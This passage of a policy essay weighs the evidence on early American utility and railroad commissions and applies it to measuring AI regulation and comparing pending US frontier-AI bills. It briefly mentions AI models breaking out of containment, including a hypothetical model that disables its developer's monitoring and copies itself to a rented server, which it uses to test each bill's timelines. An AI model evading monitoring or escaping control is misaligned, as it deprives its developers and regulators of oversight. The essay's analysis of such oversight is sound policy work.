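Congress could set a national minimum and let states enforce it. A federal commission could override a particular state rule after a hearing if it found a real conflict, as the ICC did for Shreveport. Congress should not cancel the state laws before a federal replacement is working. Since a president can now halt a federal commission by firing its members, state attorneys general should also have the power to sue under the federal law, as they do under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Companies would face some inconsistent lawsuits, but a developer could not escape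 oversight just by winning over one administration.

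## Testing whether regulation worked and who gained

The case for copying these designs depends partly on whether the early commissions did any good. Economists began testing this with statistics in 1962. Their results conflict, partly because the data are limited and states did not adopt commissions at random.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

States that created commissions differed from states that did not. Suppose electricity prices in two groups of states changed like this:

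| Price per kilowatt-hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that created a commission | 8 cents | 7 cents | −12.5% |
| States that did not | 12 cents | 9 cents | −25% |

Commissions seem to have raised the price of electricity by a cent. In states with commissions, the price fell from 8 cents to 7, while in states without them it fell by a quarter, from 12 cents to 9. If it had also fallen by a quarter in the states with commissions, customers there would have paid 6 cents. Comparing only the later prices would suggest that commissions made electricity 2 cents cheaper, but prices in those states were already 4 cents lower before regulation, perhaps because they had more water power.

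Comparing the changes is better, but it assumes that prices in both groups would otherwise have moved at the same pace. Expensive states may have had more waste to cut. If so, their prices would have fallen faster anyway, and the commissions may have done no harm.

Researchers therefore need figures from before the commissions existed. They have them for electricity because the Census Bureau happened to survey power companies in 1902, before most states began regulating them, and repeated the survey every five years. All the main electricity studies use these surveys, so any errors in the data would affect every study.

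### Did commissions lower electricity prices?

George Stigler and Claire Friedland published the first major test in 1962, nine years before Stigler published his theory of regulation. They compared electricity prices in states with and without commissions in the early 1920s, when about a third of states had none. After allowing for income, city population, fuel prices and water power, they found that prices differed by less than 5 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Most economists had assumed that commissions made prices much lower.

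The small estimate was partly a mistake. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, repeated the calculation with Friedland's original data and described the result in Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had coded regulated states as 10 instead of the usual 1, and had used common logarithms instead of the natural ones they needed. A 25 percent price cut is about −0.125 in common logarithms. Coding regulated states as 10 divides that by ten, giving −0.0125, which looks like a cut of about 1 percent when read as a natural logarithm.

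The corrected figures imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. These estimates were still statistically weak, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit or no benefit.

The economist Gregg Jarrell noticed that Stigler and Friedland had really compared state regulation with city regulation. In states without a commission, cities still regulated electric companies through franchises, which were contracts to use the streets.

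In *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978), Jarrell found that states with competitive electricity markets adopted state regulation first, and that profits then rose, as did prices relative to those in other states. Lyon and Wilson, in *Capture or contract* (2012), describe the price result as a slower fall in prices in states that adopted regulation before 1917.

Jarrell concluded that the companies had wanted protection from competition. The timing is consistent with this, but the states that switched early already had low prices, so they may have had less room for further cuts. Profits may also have been recovering from price wars.

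*Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (Upadhyaya and Mixon, 1995) tried to deal with this by treating regulation as both a cause of prices and a response to them. It concluded that authorities tended to regulate when falling prices were hurting producers. This supports Jarrell if the model separated cause from response.

### Did commissions encourage investment?

Higher prices don't prove capture, because the extra revenue may have paid for power plants that customers needed. A company could not move a power station after building it, so city officials could demand bribes or force its rates down. If a state commission offered fairer treatment, investors might lend more cheaply and companies might build more. Economists call this explanation the contract theory, because it treats regulation as a long-term agreement between a company and its customers.

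Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, used data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919 to test how state regulation affected borrowing costs. Regulation lowered them, but only slightly. Customers therefore seem to have benefited little from the cheaper capital that Samuel Insull had promised. Hausman and Neufeld also found higher output in regulated states.

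Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, estimated how different conditions changed the chance that a state without a commission would adopt one. States adopted commissions sooner if they were short of generating capacity, were wealthier, had fewer homes with electricity, or had a lot of industry and coal mining. So residents who wanted electricity may have influenced adoption, as well as companies that wanted protection. This selection can also mislead comparisons of states with and without commissions, because a state with too few power plants will probably build many more whether or not it has a commission.

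Neufeld reached a similar view in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities* (2008). He found that efforts to protect existing investments fitted the pattern of adoption better than a fight over monopoly profits did. But a legislature's reasons for creating a commission don't show what the commission later did.

Lyon and Wilson looked at what happened afterwards. Both theories allow for higher prices, but their predictions about construction differ. Companies should build more under the contract theory, because their investments are safer, and less under the capture theory, because a monopolist that raises its price sells less electricity and needs fewer generators.

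Lyon and Wilson used the surveys from 1902 to 1937 to measure how much private generating capacity grew in each five-year period. They allowed for population growth, existing capacity, how heavily companies used that capacity, and lasting differences between states. Without state regulation, capacity grew by an average of 117 percent in five years. In the fullest version of their main model, regulation cut that growth by 51 percentage points. They estimated that without regulation, the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more capacity in 1937. The figure was 195 percent for fast-growing California and 2 percent for New Hampshire.

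The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. A simpler version of the analysis, which ignored lasting differences between states, showed almost no effect. By the 1920s most states had commissions, so the later surveys offer few unregulated states for comparison. Lyon and Wilson also had to treat all commissions as identical and count each one as starting three years after its law passed. Wisconsin's law let its commission keep out competitors and control additions to capacity, according to the Cato Institute's history of electricity regulation. Some of the generators that were never built may therefore have been unneeded duplicates. But Lyon and Wilson also found slower growth in output, which is harder to explain that way.

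The studies conflict most directly over output. Hausman and Neufeld found higher output in regulated states, while Jarrell found that output grew more slowly there, as did Lyon and Wilson. Both findings could be true if the states that regulated early started ahead and lost part of their lead. On balance, the evidence is against the claim that state commissions produced a building boom, but it doesn't settle whether they raised or lowered electricity prices.

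### What railroad shares did in 1887

The effects of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 are harder to test because it covered every interstate railroad at once. Economists have mostly used share prices, which should rise when investors learn that a law will increase profits. Suppose a railroad's shares normally move in line with the market. If they rise 5 percent in a month when the market rises 2 percent, the extra 3 percent is an abnormal return, which the researcher attributes to news about the law.

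Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that the Act raised railroad share prices and that the 1890s court decisions weakening the ICC lowered them. She took this as support for Kolko's view that the railroads wanted help enforcing their cartels. If investors had seen the ICC as hostile to the railroads, share prices would normally have risen when it lost power.

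In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) instead thought the rule against charging more for a short trip than for a longer one could help both railroads and local shippers at the expense of long-distance shippers.

Suppose it costs a railroad $10 to haul any carload. During a rate war, it carries 100 local carloads at $30 each and 100 long-distance carloads at $14 each, and earns $2,400 above hauling costs. Under the new rule, it charges $24 for both and loses 10 long-distance carloads, but earns $2,660 above hauling costs. Local shippers save $6 a carload, while the remaining long-distance shippers pay $10 more.

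The rule also discourages another rate war. Cutting the long-distance rate to $20 might win 50 more carloads and bring in an extra $140 on that traffic. But the railroad would have to cut its local rate too, which would cost it $400. The railroad can keep the higher long-distance rate because its competitors, unlike steamboats, are under the same rule.

To test this, Gilligan and colleagues used monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and for coal companies, which shipped a lot of freight over short distances. They looked for abnormal returns around the *Wabash* decision of October 1886 and around the ICC's first months in 1887. The combined gains were 15.8 percent for coal companies, 13.1 percent for southern railroads, 11.0 percent for railroads in the main eastern cartel, and between 2 and 5 percent for the other three groups.

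The railroads whose cartels kept breaking down did not gain the most from the Act, as they should have if it had worked mainly by strengthening cartels. Gains were larger where railroads earned higher returns, and Gilligan and colleagues took those returns as a sign of local monopolies. This is a weak test because it compares only five groups of railroads.

In the 1987 draft, the ICC's first rulings on short and long trips raised railroad share prices, but in the version Gilligan and colleagues published in 1990, those rulings took away some of the earlier gains. The researchers admitted that this did not fit the idea that the rule on such trips had been an important part of early regulation.

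Long-distance railroad rates rose moderately after 1887, as a successful cartel would want, and local rates fell. But strong demand for freight could also have raised long-distance rates and made private agreements easier to keep, so the rates alone don't show whether the Act helped cartels. It may have helped them somewhat, since published rates made secret discounts easier to spot, but the evidence doesn't show that helping cartels was its main effect.

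Choosing which dates to study is another weakness of share-price tests. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that share prices had surprisingly little power to detect their effects, because investors had usually expected the announcements. The *Wabash* ruling also freed railroads from state control of interstate rates, so their shares might have risen even if no federal law had followed.

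Later share prices, by contrast, are hard to reconcile with the view that the railroads had captured the ICC. Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, found that several of the commission's decisions between 1910 and 1917, when it repeatedly refused rate increases, caused significant losses for shareholders. Railroad shares then rose sharply when the federal government took over the railroads in 1917, so investors evidently preferred even federal control to the ICC. This fits Albro Martin's complaint that the ICC was too strict, though a loss to shareholders doesn't show that the public lost too.

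### Votes in the House of Representatives

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast also studied how the Act got through Congress, in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989). They argued that different interests were strong in each chamber, so the bill had to give something to both railroads and local shippers to pass. In their statistical test, they tried to predict each House member's position on two votes from his district's railroads, farmland and location. In the first vote, in July 1886, members chose John Reagan's stricter bill over Shelby Cullom's milder one by 134 to 104. In the second, in January 1887, they passed the final compromise.

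Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, reanalyzed the votes using each member's general political position, based on his voting across many issues. On the choice between Reagan's bill and Cullom's, general position correctly predicted 92 percent of votes, and the local economic measures predicted 81 percent. On the final vote, the figures were 84 and 82 percent, hardly better than guessing that everyone voted with the majority.

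Members from the former Confederate states backed Reagan's bill by 57 to 4, and a theory about Midwestern shippers largely fails to explain their votes. But a member's general political position isn't separate from economic interest. Northern investors increasingly controlled the South's railroads, so a southern member's dislike of big corporations might also reflect his voters' freight bills. The votes are better evidence of who wanted the Act than of who gained from it.

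### Why a rise in company value does not prove capture

Share prices already reflect the laws investors expect, so they can rise when a law that hurts shareholders passes. Suppose a railroad's shares would be worth $100 with no law, $90 under a mild law and $70 under a harsh one. If investors are sure that one of the two laws will pass and think them equally likely, they will pay $80. When Congress passes the mild law, the shares rise to $90, a gain of 12.5 percent, even though shareholders are $10 a share worse off than they would be with no law.

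A law can also help both a company and its customers. Ending secret rebates saved railroads money and protected small millers. Coal companies' shares rose along with the railroads', which suggests that at least some customers expected to gain. To show capture, a researcher would need evidence that the public lost, such as higher prices without better service, or fewer new competitors.

Studies of share prices can miss the competitors that regulation kept out, because a company that never got permission to raise money has no share price. In the early twentieth century, some states had "blue sky" laws that required a regulator's permission to sell shares to the public. Earlier studies found that these laws benefited companies already on the stock market. *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation* (Mahoney and Mei, 2025) found that manufacturing capital grew more slowly in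 states with such laws, though the regulators may have stopped some frauds.

Share prices would be an even worse guide to the effects of an AI law. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so news about model testing might barely affect their shares.

### What to record before an AI law starts

With New York's AI law about to take effect, little time is left to record how developers behave without it. State officials or independent researchers should start collecting these figures, with developers' help where necessary:

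- how long outside testers have with each model before release, and how many attempts they make at each dangerous task
- how often a model's safeguards fail against a standard set of attacks
- how many AI agent runs each developer checks, how many incidents it finds, and how long it takes to notice them
- what customers pay and how many new developers enter the market, so that the law's costs are visible too

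Developers should also keep secure copies of their old models and safeguards. Nobody can now inspect a freight train from 1889, but a tester in 2030 could run a new test on a model from 2026 to get a baseline, even for dangers that nobody had thought to measure in 2026.

Jarrell's method of comparing states won't work well for AI, because a company that improves its testing for New York has improved it for Texas too. A regulator could instead phase in a new duty, such as an audit, company by company in random order. But if it audited three of six large developers first, and all three did better than all of the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in twenty, because there are twenty ways to choose three companies from six.

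Comparing products instead of developers would give a stronger test. Suppose the six developers have 120 agent products between them. The regulator could inspect a random half in the first year and compare how quickly the developers fixed faults in each half. Developers might apply what they learned from the inspections to their uninspected products, which would improve safety but make the inspections look less useful than they were.

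Another test is to compare companies just above a size threshold with those just below it. Under the state laws' $500 million threshold, a developer earning $520 million a year has duties that one earning $480 million does not, though the two are probably similar in most other ways. If dozens of companies were near the threshold, a clear difference in safety practices between the two groups would be good evidence of the law's effect. But there may be only two or three, and some may deliberately stay below it. An unusual cluster just under the threshold would suggest that they do. The comparison would also be weak evidence about the largest developers, which are far above the threshold.

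### Why catastrophes cannot be the test

Railroad regulators could count deaths from coupling cars because there were many every year. Suppose, by contrast, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year without a regulator and 1 percent with one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82 percent without the regulator and 90 percent with it. After ten such years, someone who initially thought the regulator was equally likely to have halved the risk or done nothing should be only about 53 percent confident that it had worked. At the higher risk, the chance of having had no catastrophe would fall below 5 percent only after almost 150 years.

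A catastrophe wouldn't prove that the regulator had failed, either, because even at the lower risk, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 10 percent. If one happened, investigators could still learn a lot from its causes.

The regulator therefore has to use intermediate measures, and companies will have reasons to make them look good. Jarrell reported in 1979 that electric companies' assets had unusually high book values under state regulation, which he attributed to their influence over the commissions. Lyon and Wilson point out that the companies could therefore have appeared to be investing more while they were building more slowly. Counting kilowatts avoided that trick. An AI regulator could start with these measures:

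| Measure | How a company could game it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards | Train the model on the known test | Keep some attacks secret and replace them often |
| Incidents per million agent runs | Look less carefully, or add many trivial runs | Have examiners search a random sample of logs |
| Time taken to notice and report an incident | Pretend to have found it later | Compare the report with staff messages and alerts |
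| Share of serious audit findings fixed within 90 days | Call serious faults minor | Let the auditor grade them and test the repairs |
| Days of outside testing before release | Give testers an older or weaker model | Check that the tested and released versions match |

A good law may make incident counts rise by improving detection. To separate better detection from worse behavior, the regulator could plant harmless fake incidents in a developer's logs. Suppose it plants 20 and the developer finds 12, or 60 percent. If the developer also reports 30 real incidents, about 50 probably occurred. If the developer finds 18 of 20 fakes the next year and reports 45 real incidents, about 50 probably occurred again. Reports have risen by half, but the estimated number of incidents has stayed the same. This works only if the fakes are about as hard to find as the real incidents.

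None of these measures is certain to track the risk of catastrophe, because a developer could do well on all of them and still miss a danger nobody had tested for. The regulator should choose its main measures before a rule takes effect, state what result would make it change the rule, and give outside researchers as much of the data as security allows. The coding error in the 1962 electricity study came to light only decades later, and Peltzman could correct the figures because Friedland still had the data.

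## Judging current American AI bills by the commission record

Members of Congress have seen three detailed proposals for overseeing frontier AI developers. A House bill would let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model, a Senate bill would have the Energy Department test models, and a draft from Anthropic would require the government to persuade a judge before stopping one. None had become law by early December 2026. The two bills will die if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

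### Where the proposals came from

The House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), began as part of a broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the sponsors introduced a separate bill on frontier models, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the earlier draft. The new bill leaves out a useful section of the draft that protected whistleblowers (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, 2026).

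Obernolte says the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk without undermining innovation, and would give developers clear rules. His cosponsor Scott Franklin stresses that it focuses on a handful of companies (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but asked for further improvements.

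After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). No AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan proposed revisions in November.

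Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. Hawley argued that national security, civil liberties and workers should not come second to AI. Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market without basic testing.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16, 2026. Like Samuel Insull in 1898, the company was asking for a particular kind of regulation. A spokesperson said the draft represented "sensible policies" that Anthropic had been urging lawmakers to adopt since June (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

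| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Developers above the same computing threshold, whatever their size | Frontier AI companies |
| What somebody must disclose | Safety frameworks, a report on each new model, serious incidents | Code, training data and weights, if the Energy Department asks | Imminent risks, which evaluators report to the Commerce Department |
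| Who tests | Licensed evaluators, whom the largest developers hire | The Energy Department, with outside evaluators where feasible | Evaluators who certify themselves, and whom developers may pay |
| Who can stop a release | The secretary of commerce | Nobody, if the developer cooperates with testing | A federal court |
| Who has to go to court | The developer, to overturn a final order | The government, to collect a fine | The Commerce Department, to get an order |
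| Who has to prove the case | The secretary at a department hearing, then the developer in court | The government | The Commerce Department |
| Who is in charge | The secretary of commerce and an under secretary | The secretary of energy | The Commerce Department |
| State AI safety laws | Overrides the main ones | Leaves them alone | Overrides the main ones and stops states from suspending models |

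### What the FRONTIER Act's evaluators could do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. Every company above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If, over the past three years, a company took in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI, it must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. Companies in the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions are good enough, which the yearly audit in Illinois mostly does not assess.

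Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent. One evaluator might put that chance at 0.5 percent and another at 2 percent, and neither could prove the other wrong, much like the experts who valued the Wisconsin street railway. The test would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for the assessments, which might narrow the disagreements.

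The evaluator would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. Reporting to both at once is a good rule because the developer can't ask for changes before officials see the report. The developer would have to publish a version with sensitive details removed, so readers would at least know which company the evaluator was criticizing.

If the evaluator recommends a change, the developer must describe what it plans to do, and the evaluator must say whether that is enough. But ignoring the evaluator's advice isn't among the violations that carry a fine under the bill. The under secretary's rules might fill this gap. If they don't, then unless the danger is imminent, the evaluator would have about as much power as Charles Francis Adams's railroad board and would have to rely on embarrassing the company.

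The developer chooses its evaluator, which the experiment in Gujarat suggests is a mistake. The license offers some protection, because the under secretary would have to revoke it if models the evaluator had approved turned out to fall short, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had not fixed it. But so few companies are in the top tier that losing one client could ruin an evaluator. The bill also protects evaluators from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe. That should make them easier to recruit, but it leaves the license as the main thing a careless evaluator could lose.

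The bill handles the computing threshold badly. It requires the under secretary to consider more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but allows only increases. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

### Orders that take effect before a lawsuit

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are much stronger. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk would have to involve certain behavior, such as helping someone make a weapon or evading the developer's control.

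A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

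This is close to the Hepburn Act's solution. The bill also addresses a problem the railroads never posed, which is that a developer could try to escape an order by releasing a slightly different model. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output. The power extends to models that a company uses only internally, which avoids the dispute Europe is having over its AI Act.

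Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer that ignored a provisional order for the full 45 days could owe $450 million. Yet no judge could review the evidence for that order until the secretary issued a final one. If the provisional order expired first, no judge would ever review the evidence, although the developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. Combining such heavy penalties with so little review could run into the objection in *Ex parte Young*. A quick hearing before a judge, with the order in force meanwhile, would fix this with little loss of safety.

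The bill does protect developers in another way. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. An official could still try to get around the rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

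### Testing without a veto at the Energy Department

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require every developer above the computing threshold to join a testing program at the Energy Department, which oversees the national nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with classified work. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model.

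This bill would give the department, from the start, the kind of inspection power the ICC lacked until 1906. But it bans release only when a developer won't cooperate, so a cooperating developer could still release a model that does badly in testing. The department would give the developer a report, recommend ways to contain the model, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. To block a model because of its test results, it would have to argue that the power to test models includes the power to forbid their release. The ICC made a similar argument about setting rates and lost in 1897.

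The fine for breaking the law would be at least $1 million a day. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would hardly deter it. The program would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so an industry that disliked it would only have to block the renewal.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft sets a similar harm threshold to the FRONTIER Act's but requires the government to do more before it can act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the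 department or the evaluators.

This would bring back the procedure of 1887, but without the rule that made a railroad rebut the ICC's findings.

The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on the market. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the omission may matter less in practice, because a judge could weigh the harm of blocking a model only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

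Anthropic has good reasons for wanting a judge involved. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models. *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law. The company is also fighting the Pentagon in court. After *Slaughter*, the president can very probably fire anyone who runs a federal AI regulator, but cannot fire a federal judge. Hashim accepts that Anthropic has been a target, but thinks the draft puts protecting the company ahead of safety. An order could take effect at once but expire unless a judge confirmed it within, say, ten days. This would protect a developer from a vindictive official without leaving a dangerous model on the market.

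The rules for evaluators are harder to defend. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own competence, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft forbids tying an evaluator's pay to the result, but a developer could still replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

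Hashim does find some parts better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, containment failures, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. A fair comparison should count these, because OpenAI and Anthropic reported containment failures in the summer of 2026.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said lawmakers had wanted to see the company's policy proposals written as a bill. He said the draft left out things the company eventually wants in law, partly because some ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company would settle for and may become the starting point for negotiations. Cimino also admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

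Anthropic may already have influenced another bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that three senators were about to propose an AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to publish the risks of their systems, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. If the anonymous sources are right, one company's objections delayed a bill that the Senate majority leader supported. But Anthropic was asking for more disclosure as well as weaker enforcement, so it was not simply trying to avoid regulation.

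### A warning two weeks before release

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a model on March 15. On March 1 its outside evaluator finds that the model can switch off the developer's monitoring and copy itself to a rented server. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government could stop the release only if it also showed that an escaped model posed an imminent risk of harm above the threshold.

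If the evaluator thinks it does, the FRONTIER Act requires the evaluator to tell the secretary of commerce by March 4. The secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. A provisional order served on March 5 would block the release until April 19 at the latest. The developer can ask for a hearing by March 15, and the secretary must decide within 30 days, by April 14. That would leave five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. If the secretary issues no final order by April 19, the developer can release the model, because the bill forbids a second provisional order based on the same facts. Congress would learn of the provisional order within three days, but the public might not hear of it until the secretary published a final order.

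The procedure is much slower if the evaluator thinks the danger is serious but not imminent:

| Latest date | What happens under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| March 8 | The evaluator tells the department and the developer that its earlier approval no longer holds |
| March 15 | The developer tells the evaluator what it will do, and can release the model the same day |
| March 22 | The evaluator says whether the developer's plan is adequate |
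| March 29 | The department receives the developer's response and the evaluator's opinion |

The model could therefore be on sale for two weeks before the department learned whether the evaluator was satisfied. The developer might choose to wait, and if its own published framework required waiting, releasing the model early could cost it up to $1 million a day. But a developer whose framework had no such requirement could release the model without waiting.

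A smaller company in the bill's middle tier would not need a licensed evaluator. If a contractor it hired made the same discovery, the contractor would have no duty to tell anyone. The incident rule probably wouldn't apply, because the model has not escaped and the rule excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. The government might first learn of the problem from the report the company published on release day.

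Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would know of the discovery on March 1 if its own testers had made it, but would have to ask to find out about a private evaluator's discovery. The department could recommend that the developer wait. It could also demand more information, which the developer would have to supply before it could lawfully release the model. That might delay the release by a few days, but a department that kept inventing questions would probably lose in court.

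Anthropic's draft also gives the evaluator 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny reports that the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment, not when it discovers the danger. If the rest of the assessment takes until March 11, the report is due on March 14. The Commerce Department would then have one day to write its own case and persuade a judge. If it failed, the developer could release the model on schedule. If people could download the weights, an order a week later would come too late.

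### Who could make the secretary act

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three likely to stop the release in time, and only if the secretary chooses to act. The evaluator must send a warning, but the secretary doesn't have to answer it. The secretary must give written reasons for a final order but not for failing to act. A developer could sue over a final order, but nobody could challenge a refusal to issue one. Shippers had the same complaint about the Commerce Court. Requiring the secretary to answer every warning in writing within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would make it harder to ignore a warning quietly.

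The president can fire the secretary at will, and the secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote. The bill does not create a commission, set fixed terms or reserve seats for the other party. This structure makes emergency action faster but leaves out the voting rules that Congress could still use to restrain a president.

State attorneys general could provide some independent enforcement. Those who signed up would receive the evaluators' reports and could sue companies that broke the disclosure and evaluation rules, though they could not block a model. But the states' cases would have to stop if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation, so an administration friendly to a developer could sue first and settle cheaply.

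The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" leaves room for legal dispute, because California's law is already in force and the state could argue that its duties are not new.

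Timing is a bigger problem because the July text does not delay the ban on state rules, while many federal duties start later. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, states could lose their power to demand safety frameworks and incident reports that day. The Commerce Department would have until late August to set up an incident reporting system, and developers would not need a federal framework or audit until March 2028. If the department licensed its first evaluator in December 2027, the largest companies could wait until December 2028 to hire one. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.
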